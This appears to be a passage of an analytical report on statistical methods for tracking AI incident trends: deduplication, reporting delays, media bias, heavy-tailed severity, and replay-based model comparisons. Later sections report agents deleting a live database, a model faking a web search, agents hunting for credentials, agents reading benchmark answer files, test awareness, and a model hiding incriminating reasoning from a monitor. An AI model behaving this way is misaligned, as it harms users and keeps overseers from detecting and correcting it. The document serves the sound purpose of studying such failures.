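An analyst should first make sure each entry describes a separate event. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for American cases involving chatbots and self-harm, and found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and composite stories, 1 case remained for 2024 and 3 for 2025. A composite story is an article about a general pattern, such as a professional body's warning about companion chatbots, rather than a particular event.

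The monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so coverage that appears later can become a new entry. A death may make the news once when it happens, again when the family sues and again when the company settles. The most newsworthy incidents therefore tend to produce the most duplicates, which can inflate average severity as well as the incident count.

The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates because people edit it, but it also contains composite entries. When Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate the number of harmful conversations behind each entry, the total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two composite entries accounted for almost all of the increase.

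Removing duplicates assumes that the analyst can tell when two reports describe the same event. Shaffer Shane and colleagues reduced 895 posts on the social network X to 698 incidents. They grouped posts with similar wording, merged groups that concerned the same product and type of action within 60 days if their texts were similar enough, and checked 14 viral incidents by hand. They acknowledge that this can merge separate incidents. If two people lost files to the same coding agent in the same month, the method might well count them as one incident. Such mistakes would become more common as incidents became more common, so the method could understate growth.

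### Correcting for delays

Some recent incidents are always missing from incident databases, which makes the latest months look safer than they were. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with nowcasting, a method from disease surveillance. The method estimates, from past reporting delays, what share of a recent month's incidents should be in the database by now, then divides the current count by that share. If 20% usually arrive by the end of the month, a count of 4 becomes an estimate of 20. This fivefold increase is the largest correction the paper allows for deepfakes, and at that level one more reported incident adds five to the estimate.

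Reporting delays vary widely by subject. For deepfake incidents since 2021, the median delay is one day, and 97.7% appear within four months. For autonomous vehicle incidents, the mean delay is 170 days. Abraham and colleagues fitted a curve to these vehicle delays with a median of only about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports accounts for the high mean.

Their correction assumes that reporting delays follow a log-normal distribution, do not depend on severity and stay much the same over time. The assumption about severity looks doubtful, since a fatal crash makes the news the same day, while a scrape may become known only when somebody reviews the company's history. Delays probably depend on deployment mode too. News of a deleted database can spread within days, whereas harm from bad advice may first become public in a lawsuit. Using a single delay curve would scale up recent incidents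 too much where the AI acted and too little where it gave advice, so an analyst should fit a separate curve for each mode.

### Adjusting for media attention

More interest in AI can produce more reports even if harm doesn't increase. Abraham and colleagues allowed for this in the deepfake data by adding the number of Google searches for "deepfake" to a regression. Recorded incidents were 88% higher when searches were one standard deviation higher, but this association was not statistically significant (p = 0.121).

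Controlling for searches assumes that attention affects reporting but incidents do not affect attention. That is clearly false for the biggest cases, such as the deepfakes of Taylor Swift in January 2024, which caused a worldwide surge of interest. The adjustment therefore removes some real harm from the trend along with the reporting bias.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that individual failures may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine, and that the resulting underreporting probably outweighs the effect of greater public interest. In aviation, by contrast, *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites a study that found news attention per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 even as accidents became rarer. Analysts therefore cannot assume that media bias always exaggerates a trend.

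Another approach is to compare the growth in incidents with the growth in general discussion from the same source. Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked for posts on X with evidence of AI systems acting deceptively or against their users' intentions. Between the first and last months of their study, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026, unique incidents rose from 65 to 319 (4.9-fold). Posts on the subject in general rose 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold.

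Growing interest in AI on X therefore explains only part of the increase. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the rest could come from worse AI behaviour, more use of agents, or users getting better at posting convincing screenshots. More use of agents seems most likely to me, but the study didn't measure how much people used them.

### Checking news reports against California's collision records

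California's mandatory reports on autonomous vehicle testing offer a rare chance to test a news-based record of incidents. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires companies that test these vehicles to report collisions within ten days and their total autonomous miles every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with 75 driving incidents from the news-based AI Incident Database, dated July 2014 to February 2025.

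The two monthly series have a correlation of just 0.123, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall together perfectly. Shifting the news series by two months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant. (The paper gives the overlap as 85 months, although the dates it states, January 2019 to February 2025, cover 74.)

Abraham and colleagues also used each series to sort the months into six phases, such as "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated". The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.062. These figures make the news record look slightly worse than it is, because the database had no driving incidents in 46 of the 85 months, and the method puts such months in a phase that never occurs in the DMV series. In the other 39 months, the phases matched a third of the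 time. By my calculation, chance would give about 21%, so the agreement is still poor.

Differences in scope explain some of the mismatch. The news-based set covers more than California and includes Tesla cars that a human driver was supposed to supervise. One entry concerns allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance features, rather than a collision. The DMV's files contain many minor collisions that no newspaper would cover. Those files hold 793 reports, so even if all 75 news-based incidents were among them, the news would have captured fewer than one in ten.

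The DMV data and the news-based series diverged after the driverless-taxi company Cruise paused operations in October 2023, when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in the DMV data fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the news-based series, incidents averaged higher in the six months after the pause than in the six months before, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a surge in coverage. The increase was not statistically significant, but someone relying on the news could not have told that Cruise's collisions had nearly stopped.

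### Whether driving incidents per mile really fell

Abraham and colleagues also divided the number of incidents found in news reports by the autonomous miles driven in California. From December 2020 to November 2024 there were 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count was roughly flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. They think this suggests that growing deployment, rather than increasing risk, drives the number of incidents.

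That may be true, but the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the rate had no real trend, chance would produce a slope at least this steep more than a quarter of the time. The estimated fall of about 1.1 incidents per million miles over the four years would be a large improvement. But the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 3 to a rise of about 0.9, so the data are also compatible with a rise of more than half the average rate.

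A significant decline would also have been hard to interpret. The incidents come from several jurisdictions but the miles only from California, so a change in where companies operate could affect the rate. Journalists may have lost interest in minor robotaxi crashes as the cars became familiar, which would reduce recorded incidents per mile even if the cars were no safer. Dividing the collisions reported to the DMV by the miles reported to the DMV would avoid both problems.

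Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical methods alone cannot establish the level of risk from news reports, and recommend panels of experts. To illustrate this, they use the incident reports to identify Waymo's early testing in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. They assume that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so the number of incidents mostly depends on miles driven. This may be a sensible way to forecast the number of crashes, but it cannot show whether reliability changed, because they have already assumed most of the answer.

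### The deepfake case and its proxy

Deepfakes have no equivalent of miles driven, so Abraham and colleagues built a proxy for exposure from GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like. They added up the stars of eight deepfake projects and halved the weight of each star every two years, since old tools fall out of use. Using a set of 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, they ran a regression to predict each month's incidents from this index, Google searches and a smooth time trend. They then used an algorithm to look for sudden shifts in the gap between actual and predicted incidents.

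The raw count stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. The adjusted series breaks upwards earlier, in March 2022, and stays higher on average for the remaining 43 months. Abraham and colleagues interpret this as a lasting shift to higher risk and say the break coincides with the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion. The timing does not fit for Roop, whose repository was created on 28 May 2023, 14 months after the break, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software.

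The date of the break is also unstable. Depending on the half-life used for the stars, the main break falls in either September 2021 or February 2022. An analysis with more segments has upward steps in October 2021 and January 2023 but none in March 2022. Recorded deepfake incidents probably started to outgrow the proxy between late 2021 and early 2023, but the method cannot link this to the release of a particular tool. Because the regression already includes a time trend, the adjusted series measures departures from a smooth curve, so a break may partly reflect a poor fit.

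Stars are a weak proxy for deepfake use because people can star a project without using it to make a deepfake, and a scammer who clones a voice with a paid app adds no stars. If scammers moved from free software to paid services, incidents per star would rise even if each deepfake were no more harmful. Stars also depend on publicity, so the index partly measures the media attention that the regression should separate from use.

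The adjusted level at the end of the series depends heavily on the proxy. In the version with more segments, February to September 2025 has more incidents per month (13.2) than any other period, but its adjusted level is close to the long-run average because the proxy index also grew. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether risk fell or the index just grew faster than the incident count.

GitHub stars are reasonable evidence that deepfake tools became easier to get, but they are not a good enough denominator for a rate of harm. Even with a perfect denominator, the rate would reveal little about reliability, because when a deepfake fools its victim, the tool has worked as the scammer intended.

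### What mandatory reporting would and would not repair

A legal duty to report would make the record depend less on what journalists find interesting, and it could capture a much larger share of incidents. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator. Most of those reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. This suggests that AI regulators should collect reports from users and customers as well as developers.

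Companies can only report the incidents they know about, however, and how much they know depends on deployment mode. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that self-driving systems tend to record and transmit detailed data, while the maker of a car with driver assistance may not learn of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. A manufacturer with better data can therefore report more crashes than a competitor whose cars are no safer. Similarly, an AI developer may have a log of the command that deleted a database, but nobody records what a user did after reading bad advice. Mandatory reporting could even widen the difference in how fully incidents are reported in each mode.

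Reporting duties also work less well when reporting can harm the person who does it. Wei and Heim warn that the prospect of fines can deter reports, and *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites interviews in which pilots in Greece said they stayed silent for fear of blame. Public access is also limited. International rules govern how countries investigate air accidents, but only 57% of 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023 had a published final report. The AI laws now in force or planned cover few incidents and mostly do not require publication.

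Changes to reporting rules can raise or lower the number of reported incidents without any change in safety. Since June 2025, American companies have not had to report a minor collision in which another vehicle hits a self-driving car if they expect the damage to be $1,000 or less. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) says the agency wanted to filter out many crashes in which the self-driving car was stationary. Other drivers often rear-end automated cars, so the number of reports should fall even if the cars crash just as often. The agency also decided against requiring reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies.

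A new reporting duty affects the record most when it starts. Suppose a law raises the reporting propensity for acting incidents from 10% to 60% in the later year of the running example. The record then grows fiftyfold, from 145 incidents to 7,260. Recorded failures per million acting tasks rise from 10 to 48, although the true rate fell by a fifth. Companies that search their old logs for incidents can cause a similar jump.

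The analyst can correct for this if the news-based database keeps running alongside the official one. In the later year, the official database has 7,200 acting incidents and the news-based one has 1,200, a sixth as many. Multiplying the earlier year's 100 news-based incidents by six gives 600, or 60 per million tasks. The rate then falls from 60 to 48 per million, which is the true 20% decline.

This works only if the new duty doesn't change news coverage, which is unlikely if journalists start to use the official reports as a source. If that raised the news-based count to 1,800, the multiplier would be four, the estimate for the earlier year would be 40 per million, and the models would appear to have become 20% worse. So the analyst should exclude from the news-based count any incident that journalists learned about only through an official report.

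## Testing whether severity has risen within a mode

In the running example, every acting failure causes exactly 20 units of harm. The harm from real failures varies widely, from wasting someone's afternoon to destroying a company, which makes it hard to tell whether acting failures have become more harmful.

### Why the average is unreliable

Harm from computer failures is usually heavy-tailed, meaning that a few incidents account for most of it. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) covers 2,476 malicious cyber incidents with known financial losses. The median loss was $150,000, but the mean was $17.8 million, about 120 times the median. Data breaches are similar. Among the 1,713 large American breaches in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019), the biggest exposed 3 billion personal records, over a fifth of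 the total.

A single incident can greatly change the average. If 100 agent incidents cost an average of $1 million, one more that costs $1 billion raises the average to about $11 million.

Statisticians often describe such tails with the Pareto distribution:

Pr(X > x) = (x/u)^(−α), for x > u

X is the severity of an incident, u is the level at which the tail starts, and α is the tail exponent. A smaller α means a heavier tail. An incident in the tail has a 1% chance of a severity above 10u if α is 2, and a 10% chance if α is 1.

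The mean is αu/(α − 1) when α is above 1, and infinite when α is 1 or less. The variance is infinite when α is 2 or less. When α = 1, for example, incidents ten times as severe are ten times as rare, so those between 1 and 10 units add as much to the mean as those between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. The distribution has no upper limit, so these equal contributions add up to an infinite mean.

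When α is below 1, the average severity of recorded incidents is finite but tends to grow as more incidents are recorded. If α is 0.5, doubling the number of incidents typically makes the worst one four times as severe and doubles the average. More use or better reporting could therefore raise average severity even if the distribution stayed the same. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that the upper bound of severity appears to be rising, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful death cases in 2025. That may be right, but growing use alone also tends to make the worst recorded case more severe.

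Real harm has an upper limit. For example, nobody can steal more records than exist. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (2015) fitted a Pareto tail with α = 0.47 and a maximum of 152 million records. The limit makes the mean finite, at 3.1 million records, but the standard deviation is 13 million. An analyst would need about 1,760 large breaches to estimate the mean with a standard error of 10% of its value.

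Whether the mean is infinite also depends as much on the chosen model as on the data. Wheatley and colleagues found that a lognormal distribution, which always has a finite mean and variance, fitted recent hacking breaches about as well as a Pareto distribution with a ceiling.

### How a shift between modes fattens the tail

A change in the mix of modes can make the overall tail heavier even when severity within each mode stays the same. Suppose the running example's 1 unit per advisory failure and 20 units per acting failure are averages, and severity in each mode follows a Pareto distribution that doesn't change between the two years. The distribution for advisory failures has α = 3 and a minimum of 0.67 units, and the one for acting failures has α = 1.5 and a minimum of 6.67 units.

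| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Acting share of incidents | 18% | 67% |
| Mean severity | 4.45 | 13.67 |
| Incidents above 100 units | 17 | 207 |
| Share of incidents above 100 units | 0.31% | 1.15% |
| Acting incidents above 100 units, per million acting tasks | 1.72 | 1.38 |

The share of incidents above 100 units almost quadruples, because nearly all of them come from acting mode, which now produces most incidents. An analyst who fitted one Pareto tail to every incident above 1 unit would see α fall from 0.78 to 0.44. Both values imply an infinite mean, although the mean is finite in each mode.

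With a threshold of 10 units, nearly all the remaining incidents are acting ones, and the fitted α is 1.5 in both years. The last row of the table is more useful because it shows that severe acting incidents became 20% rarer per task. All acting failures fell by the same proportion, as we would expect if only their frequency changed.

### Testing one mode at a time

The analyst should set the severity scale and the threshold for a severe incident before looking at the trend, then score incidents from both periods the same way. Someone who tries five thresholds and reports the most striking result will often find a rise that is due to chance.

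The next step is to compare medians and high quantiles, such as the severity that 10% of incidents exceed. One catastrophe hardly changes these figures, but they depend on how many minor incidents are recorded. If a database of 100 incidents gains 100 trivial ones, the old median becomes the 75th percentile and severity seems to fall. Eling and colleagues found something like this in cyber losses, where a growing number of small losses kept the overall distribution from shifting upwards.

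Counting incidents above the threshold and dividing by the mode's exposure avoids this problem, because extra minor incidents do not affect the count. It also gives a billion-dollar loss no more weight than any other severe incident. This rate combines frequency and severity, so the analyst should compare it with the rate of all incidents in the mode. If severe incidents per task double while total incidents per task stay level, severity has risen. If both double, failures have become more common but the typical failure is no worse.

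Finally, the analyst can compare the fitted tails. The usual estimate of α, known as Hill's estimator, is

α = k / Σ ln(xᵢ/u)

where k is the number of incidents above u and the xᵢ are their severities. Its standard error is roughly α/√k, so with 50 incidents the estimate has a standard error of about 14%. Eling and colleagues used a method that relies less on this formula. They split each period into several consecutive groups, estimated α in each group, and tested whether the averages for the two periods differed by more than the variation among groups would explain.

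### How many severe incidents a test needs

Suppose acting mode has the same exposure in two periods, and the true rate of severe incidents doubles. If severe incidents occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, so the count in the second period has a larger variance as well as a larger mean. Taking the square root of each count makes the variances roughly equal, so the two periods are easier to compare.

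A count with mean μ has a standard deviation of √μ. A small change in the count changes its square root by 1/(2√μ) times as much. The square root of the count therefore has a standard deviation of about √μ × 1/(2√μ) = 1/2, whatever μ is. The difference between two such square roots has a standard deviation of √(1/4 + 1/4), or about 0.707.

If the expected count doubles from μ to 2μ, its square root rises by (√2 − 1)√μ, or 0.414√μ. A two-sided test at the 5% significance level requires a difference of 1.96 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of passing that test, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard deviations larger. So

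0.414√μ = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.707 = 1.98

To detect a doubling in severe incidents, the analyst needs about 23 in the first period (√μ = 4.78, so μ = 22.9) and 46 in the second. To detect a 50% rise, the analyst needs 78 and 117.

Public records of agent incidents are barely large enough for this test. The Agent Incident Registry has 70 records of real harm from semi-autonomous and fully autonomous systems over nearly five years, counting both attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker. That meets the 69 required only if the analyst counts every harmful incident as severe.

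Clustering further increases the number of incidents needed. Wheatley and colleagues found that the variance of the number of hacking breaches was 2 to 3.5 times the mean. At a ratio of 2, detecting a doubling takes 46 incidents before and 92 after, and at 3.5 it takes 80 and 160. The problem may be smaller for the most severe incidents. *Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) found that breaches of at least 500,000 records fit a Poisson distribution, although smaller ones did not.

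Exposure is rarely equal either. In the running example, acting tasks grow fifteenfold, so the test requires about 12 severe incidents in the earlier year and 366 in the later one. Even with unlimited data from the later year, it would still require about 11 incidents from the earlier year, which is a problem because hardly anyone used that mode then.

Fitting a tail can require fewer incidents than counting extreme ones, but it relies more heavily on the assumption that the tail is Pareto. Suppose α falls from 1.5 to 1.2, which doubles the chance that an incident above the threshold is at least ten times as severe as the threshold, from 3.2% to 6.3%. Detecting this change by counting those extreme incidents would take about 730 incidents above the threshold in each period. Comparing Hill estimates would take about 320, because every incident above the threshold helps to estimate α. If the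 tail isn't Pareto, less severe incidents may be a poor guide to the worst ones.

### Whether data breaches became more severe

Data breaches show how easily people can mistake chance for a trend. The security company Symantec reported that the number of personal records exposed rose by 493% from 2012 to 2013. Part of that rise came from a breach first thought to involve 200 million records, but later reports cut that figure to 3.1 million. With that correction, the rise was still 282%.

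Edwards and colleagues tested whether a stable process could produce a 282% rise in exposed records from one year to the next. They fitted models to 2,253 American data breaches from 2005 to 2015, and the best models had no trend in either the size or the frequency of breaches. In 10,000 sets of annual totals simulated from these models, a rise of that size appeared in 17.6% of the year-to-year changes.

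This shows that Symantec's figure was weak evidence of a trend, but it does not prove there was none. Edwards and colleagues chose their models with a criterion that penalises extra terms, which could have favoured a flat line even if there was a modest trend. They also found no trend when they analysed only breaches of 500,000 records or more, 93 of which were malicious. By the square-root calculation, 93 incidents are enough to detect a doubling between the two halves of the decade, but not a rise of 50%.

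Other analyses did find a change. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* estimated that α fell by 0.027 a year, a barely significant decline (p = 0.04). Wheatley and colleagues later added data up to September 2017 and separated hacking by outsiders from lost hardware, accidental disclosure and theft by insiders. Hacks exposing more than 10,000 records became 8% more frequent each year, and those exposing more than a million became 19% more frequent. The 90th percentile of hack sizes also rose, and α fell from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015. The other kinds of breach stayed roughly stable.

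Differences in the data may explain why these results differ. Edwards and colleagues grouped hacks with insider theft and card fraud, which made up about 40% of their malicious breaches and could have diluted a trend in hacking. Their data also ended two years earlier. Wheatley and colleagues themselves found no trend in the frequency of breaches above 50,000 records when they combined all types. An analyst who combines advisory and acting incidents could similarly miss a change in one mode.

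But even the rise in hacking doesn't show that hackers became more capable, because the 2019 analysis did not adjust for how much data companies held. A hacker with the same skills steals more from a bigger database. Similarly, incidents involving AI agents could become more severe because the agents gain access to more valuable systems, even if the agents are no less reliable.

Eling and colleagues compared whole distributions of losses in three databases and found no significant shift towards more severe ones, although the tail of malicious incidents had become heavier. Another version of the analysis found a shift towards larger losses from malicious incidents since 2018. Because the tails are so heavy, the result can depend on which dates, categories and databases are chosen.

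### The severity-weighted driving data

Abraham and colleagues tried a simpler test on their 75 news-based driving incidents. They weighted each incident by severity (1 for negligible, 3 for minor, 10 for substantial and 50 for severe) and added up the weights for each month. Negligible (33) and minor (39) incidents made up 96% of the sample, three incidents were substantial, and none were severe. The monthly total rose slightly from 2014 to 2025, but the trend was not significant (p = 0.078).

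Abraham and colleagues suggest that incidents may be shifting towards higher impact, because they found no trend in the unweighted count (p = 0.775). But their negative binomial regression on the monthly counts found a significant rise (p = 0.007). They say the two results are not directly comparable because the regression uses standardised time, but rescaling time does not change a p-value. If the number of incidents did rise, the weighted total would rise with it, even at constant severity. Average weight per incident would have been a better measure of severity.

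The ratings are a bigger problem, because they come from a field that measures impact on national security. The three substantial incidents were a Cruise car dragging a pedestrian, a wildfire incident involving the navigation app Waze, and allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance features. The fatal Tesla crash of May 2016 and the fatal Uber crash of March 2018 both received lower ratings. Giving both crashes the weight of 50 used for severe incidents would change the trend from a rise of 0.011 a month to a fall of about 0.005. Three substantial incidents are also far too few for a threshold test.

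### Choosing and keeping a severity scale

Measuring severity in money or records leaves less to a scorer's judgement, but the choice of unit can change the result. Wheatley and colleagues cite one study in which the cost of a breach grows with its size to the power of 0.76, and another, with larger breaches, in which the power is 0.3. If cost follows size exactly in this way, the tail exponent for cost is the tail exponent for size, α, divided by the power. The same hacking breaches, with α = 0.35 in records, would then have an exponent of 0.46 or 1.17 in dollars, and only the second gives a finite mean.

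AI incidents also include harms that have no natural unit, such as discrimination and lost privacy, so databases rate them on ordered levels. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) describes the ratings in the MIT tracker, which held 1,498 incidents in June 2026. Each incident has separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm in each of ten categories. These levels can rank incidents, but they do not show how many minor incidents equal one severe incident. Counting incidents at or above a fixed level avoids inventing weights.

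Combining the ratings can also overstate severity. One of the tracker's preset charts sorts incidents by their highest rating in any category. Suppose a scorer has a 2% chance of wrongly giving a severe rating in each of the ten categories. If the errors are independent, about 18% of incidents with no severe harm will get at least one severe rating. Testing each category separately, or choosing one main category for each incident before scoring it, would be safer.

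Scorers also need a rule for harm that someone later reverses. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, a 2026 paper on insuring AI agents, links losses from disrupted operations to how much an action can affect ("blast radius") and how well the owner can undo it ("rollback quality"). The Replit agent's deletion of a live database looked catastrophic until Jason Lemkin recovered the data. A score based on the final harm would be low because the recovery worked, even though the agent's error was serious.

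Analysts should record both the harm that would have followed without recovery and the harm that remained after it. If only the second falls, the cause is probably better backups rather than better models. They should also score every incident on what was known after a fixed time, such as 90 days. Otherwise, scores for older incidents will reflect years of lawsuits and repairs, while scores for newer ones will reflect only the first news reports.

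Severity ratings also depend on the scorer. MIT reports that its language model's ratings agree with an expert consensus about as well as two experts' ratings agree with each other, which is good enough for many purposes. But the developers have repeatedly revised the tool after spot checks, and a new version can shift the ratings.

Even a small change in how the scoring model rates severity can matter, because minor incidents far outnumber severe ones. If a year has 900 minor incidents and 23 severe ones, and a new version of the scoring model reclassifies 2.5% of the minor incidents as severe, the severe count doubles to about 46. The sample-size calculation was designed to detect a rise of that size. Analysts can prevent this by scoring both periods with the same version of the model and having people check every incident near the threshold.

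## Comparing models on the same work and modes with the same model

The models in incident records did different work, for different people, with different permissions. Experimenters can vary one factor at a time. If they give an old model and a new one the same tasks and permissions, any difference in harmful failures per task comes from the models' reliability. If they give one model the same tasks twice, once with permission to act and once only to advise, any difference comes from the deployment mode.

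The advisory half of the second experiment has to include people who check suggestions about as carefully as real travellers do. A flight assistant that only makes suggestions is safer than one that buys tickets only to the extent that travellers notice wrong dates.

### A test that varies both

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a small version of both experiments. OpenAI tested its models in realistic email, messaging, sales and other workplace applications. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions complex, but every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran each model with and without a "confirmation policy", which is a set of instructions on when to stop and ask for the user's approval, for example before a purchase. It counted the tasks that had bad outcomes, such as an unauthorised transaction or leaked data.

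| Tasks with a misaligned outcome | Without confirmation policy | With confirmation policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older model) | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (newer model) | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Astra, the newer model, had 82% fewer bad outcomes than Sol without the policy and 63% fewer with it. The policy cut bad outcomes by 57% for Sol but only 12% for Astra, which made few of the mistakes that a request for approval would have stopped. The size of each effect therefore depends on the other factor. Moving from Sol without the policy to Astra with it lowers the rate of bad outcomes by 15.8 percentage points. Kitagawa's averaging attributes 10.2 points to the model and 5.6 to the policy.

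The adversarial tasks make these rates much higher than they would be in ordinary use. The policy is also an imperfect stand-in for a change of mode, because it works only if the model obeys it, and OpenAI trains Astra to do so. Software that blocks a purchase until someone approves it would give a cleaner comparison.

An average over many tasks can also hide differences between them. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends checking whether an apparent difference between agents is an interaction between agent and task. If a new model handles purchases better but passwords worse, its average depends on the share of password tasks in the test.

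### Replaying real usage

Developers can get more realistic tasks from their own logs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. It takes a random sample of real conversations, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message and has an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, which gives a forecast of how the new model will behave after release. Once the model is released, the same grader examines real conversations with it to check the forecast.

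They tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. Where OpenAI also had a set of deliberately difficult prompts to compare, the replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, replay did no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. One forecast was 21 times too low, for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

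OpenAI used the same approach to compare Sol and Astra on 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. Each model took over at the same point in each task. A monitoring system flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval, in 73 of Sol's attempts and 34 of Astra's, a drop of 53% (95% confidence interval roughly 30% to 69%, if the flags are independent). Less serious flags fell from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%, although Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol. Each model ran with its own system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, so the comparison measures the combined effect of model and prompt.

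### Where fixed tasks mislead

Models may behave better when they suspect a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labeled at least 98.9% of the runs from each kind of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Replayed conversations looked much more like real use. In the Codex replay, Astra's written reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%. Serious flags fall by about 57% when the tasks in which either model showed such awareness are left out, so test awareness that the models wrote down does not explain the improvement.

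The monitor is a harder problem because it relies partly on a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. If the monitor were only 47% as likely to catch a serious action by Astra as one by Sol, the two models could have taken such actions equally often. A detection gap that large seems unlikely for actions such as deleting data, which show up in the commands, but a smaller gap could account for part of the drop.

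Testing an agent also requires systems for it to act on. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict, so developers simulate the responses of outside software. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes giving the new model the responses that the old one received. This takes little work, but the record has no responses to commands that the old model never ran, and those commands matter most when the two models behave differently.

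OpenAI instead has a language model generate the responses. Williams and colleagues had another model try to pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated runs. Random guessing would pick the simulated run 50% of the time. The judge model picked it 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra information, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. In the Astra comparison, it picked the simulated run 42.6% of the time.

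Tests of this size are unlikely to detect rare failures. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. To have a good chance of detecting that a new model had halved the rate, a developer would need about 46 such disasters from the old model, and so would have to replay about 460 million conversations through each model. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, which helps only if someone can recognise which conversations are risky.

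Tasks also go out of date as people start using more capable models for new things. Comparing models on the same old tasks helps isolate changes in reliability, but it is a poor way to forecast harm because the next serious incident may occur on a new task. For GPT-5.4, the change in conversations mattered surprisingly little. Williams and colleagues calculate that with perfectly realistic simulation, their largest forecasting error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They caution that this is not evidence about what would happen if model capabilities expanded suddenly.

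Outside researchers can run a weaker version of this comparison by replaying conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 63.9% of cases, these replays correctly predicted which of two OpenAI models would misbehave less. That is better than chance, but the conversations predate most agent use.

### Whether reliability is keeping up with capability

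The most detailed independent comparison is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University. It tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks that require web browsing and handling files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the study used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that have no known errors.

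They define reliability differently from the failure rate on a fixed task, which is closer to what they call accuracy. Their measures describe how an agent fails:

- Consistency asks whether an agent gets the same result each time. They ran every task five times and scored it (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successes. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The full measure also compares the steps and the cost of each run.
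- Robustness is accuracy after a disturbance, such as a rephrased instruction or a broken tool, divided by normal accuracy.
- Predictability is how closely the agent's stated confidence matches its success.
- Safety combines how often the agent breaks a rule, such as refunding too much, with how severe the violations are.

The overall score is an average of the first three. It leaves out safety because an average could hide rare disasters.

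In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent completed 16.7% of its tasks and scored 0.69 for reliability, while the most accurate completed 80.0% and scored 0.85. The most accurate agent therefore had about a quarter of the other's failure rate, but its shortfall from a perfect reliability score was still about half as large. The latest models made small gains on τ-bench. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

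Harmful failures may still have become less common. An agent that fails every task in the same way gets a perfect score for outcome consistency, so the overall score can stay flat while failures become much rarer. The safety figures are more relevant to incidents. The three agents with accuracy below 30% broke rules in 14% to 33% of tasks, compared with 1% to 6% for the four with accuracy above 74%. The stronger agents' violations were not clearly milder. On a scale where 1 is the worst, their average severity ranged from 0.12 to 0.53, compared with 0.27 to 0.60 for the weaker agents. A language model judged both the violations and their severity, and the strongest agents committed so few violations that their severity averages are very uncertain.

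Agents working on GAIA could also originally read the correct answers in a file or find copies of the benchmark online, which would have made newer, more resourceful models look better than they were. The team has since fixed these problems. The sample is also far too small to estimate how often disasters happen. Even if an agent ran the 26 airline tasks five times each without a severe violation, its true rate of such violations could be as high as about 2%.

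In *New Paper*, a post about the research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain why they could be wrong about slow progress. A straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years. They reject that projection because they expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the one from 99% to 99.9%.

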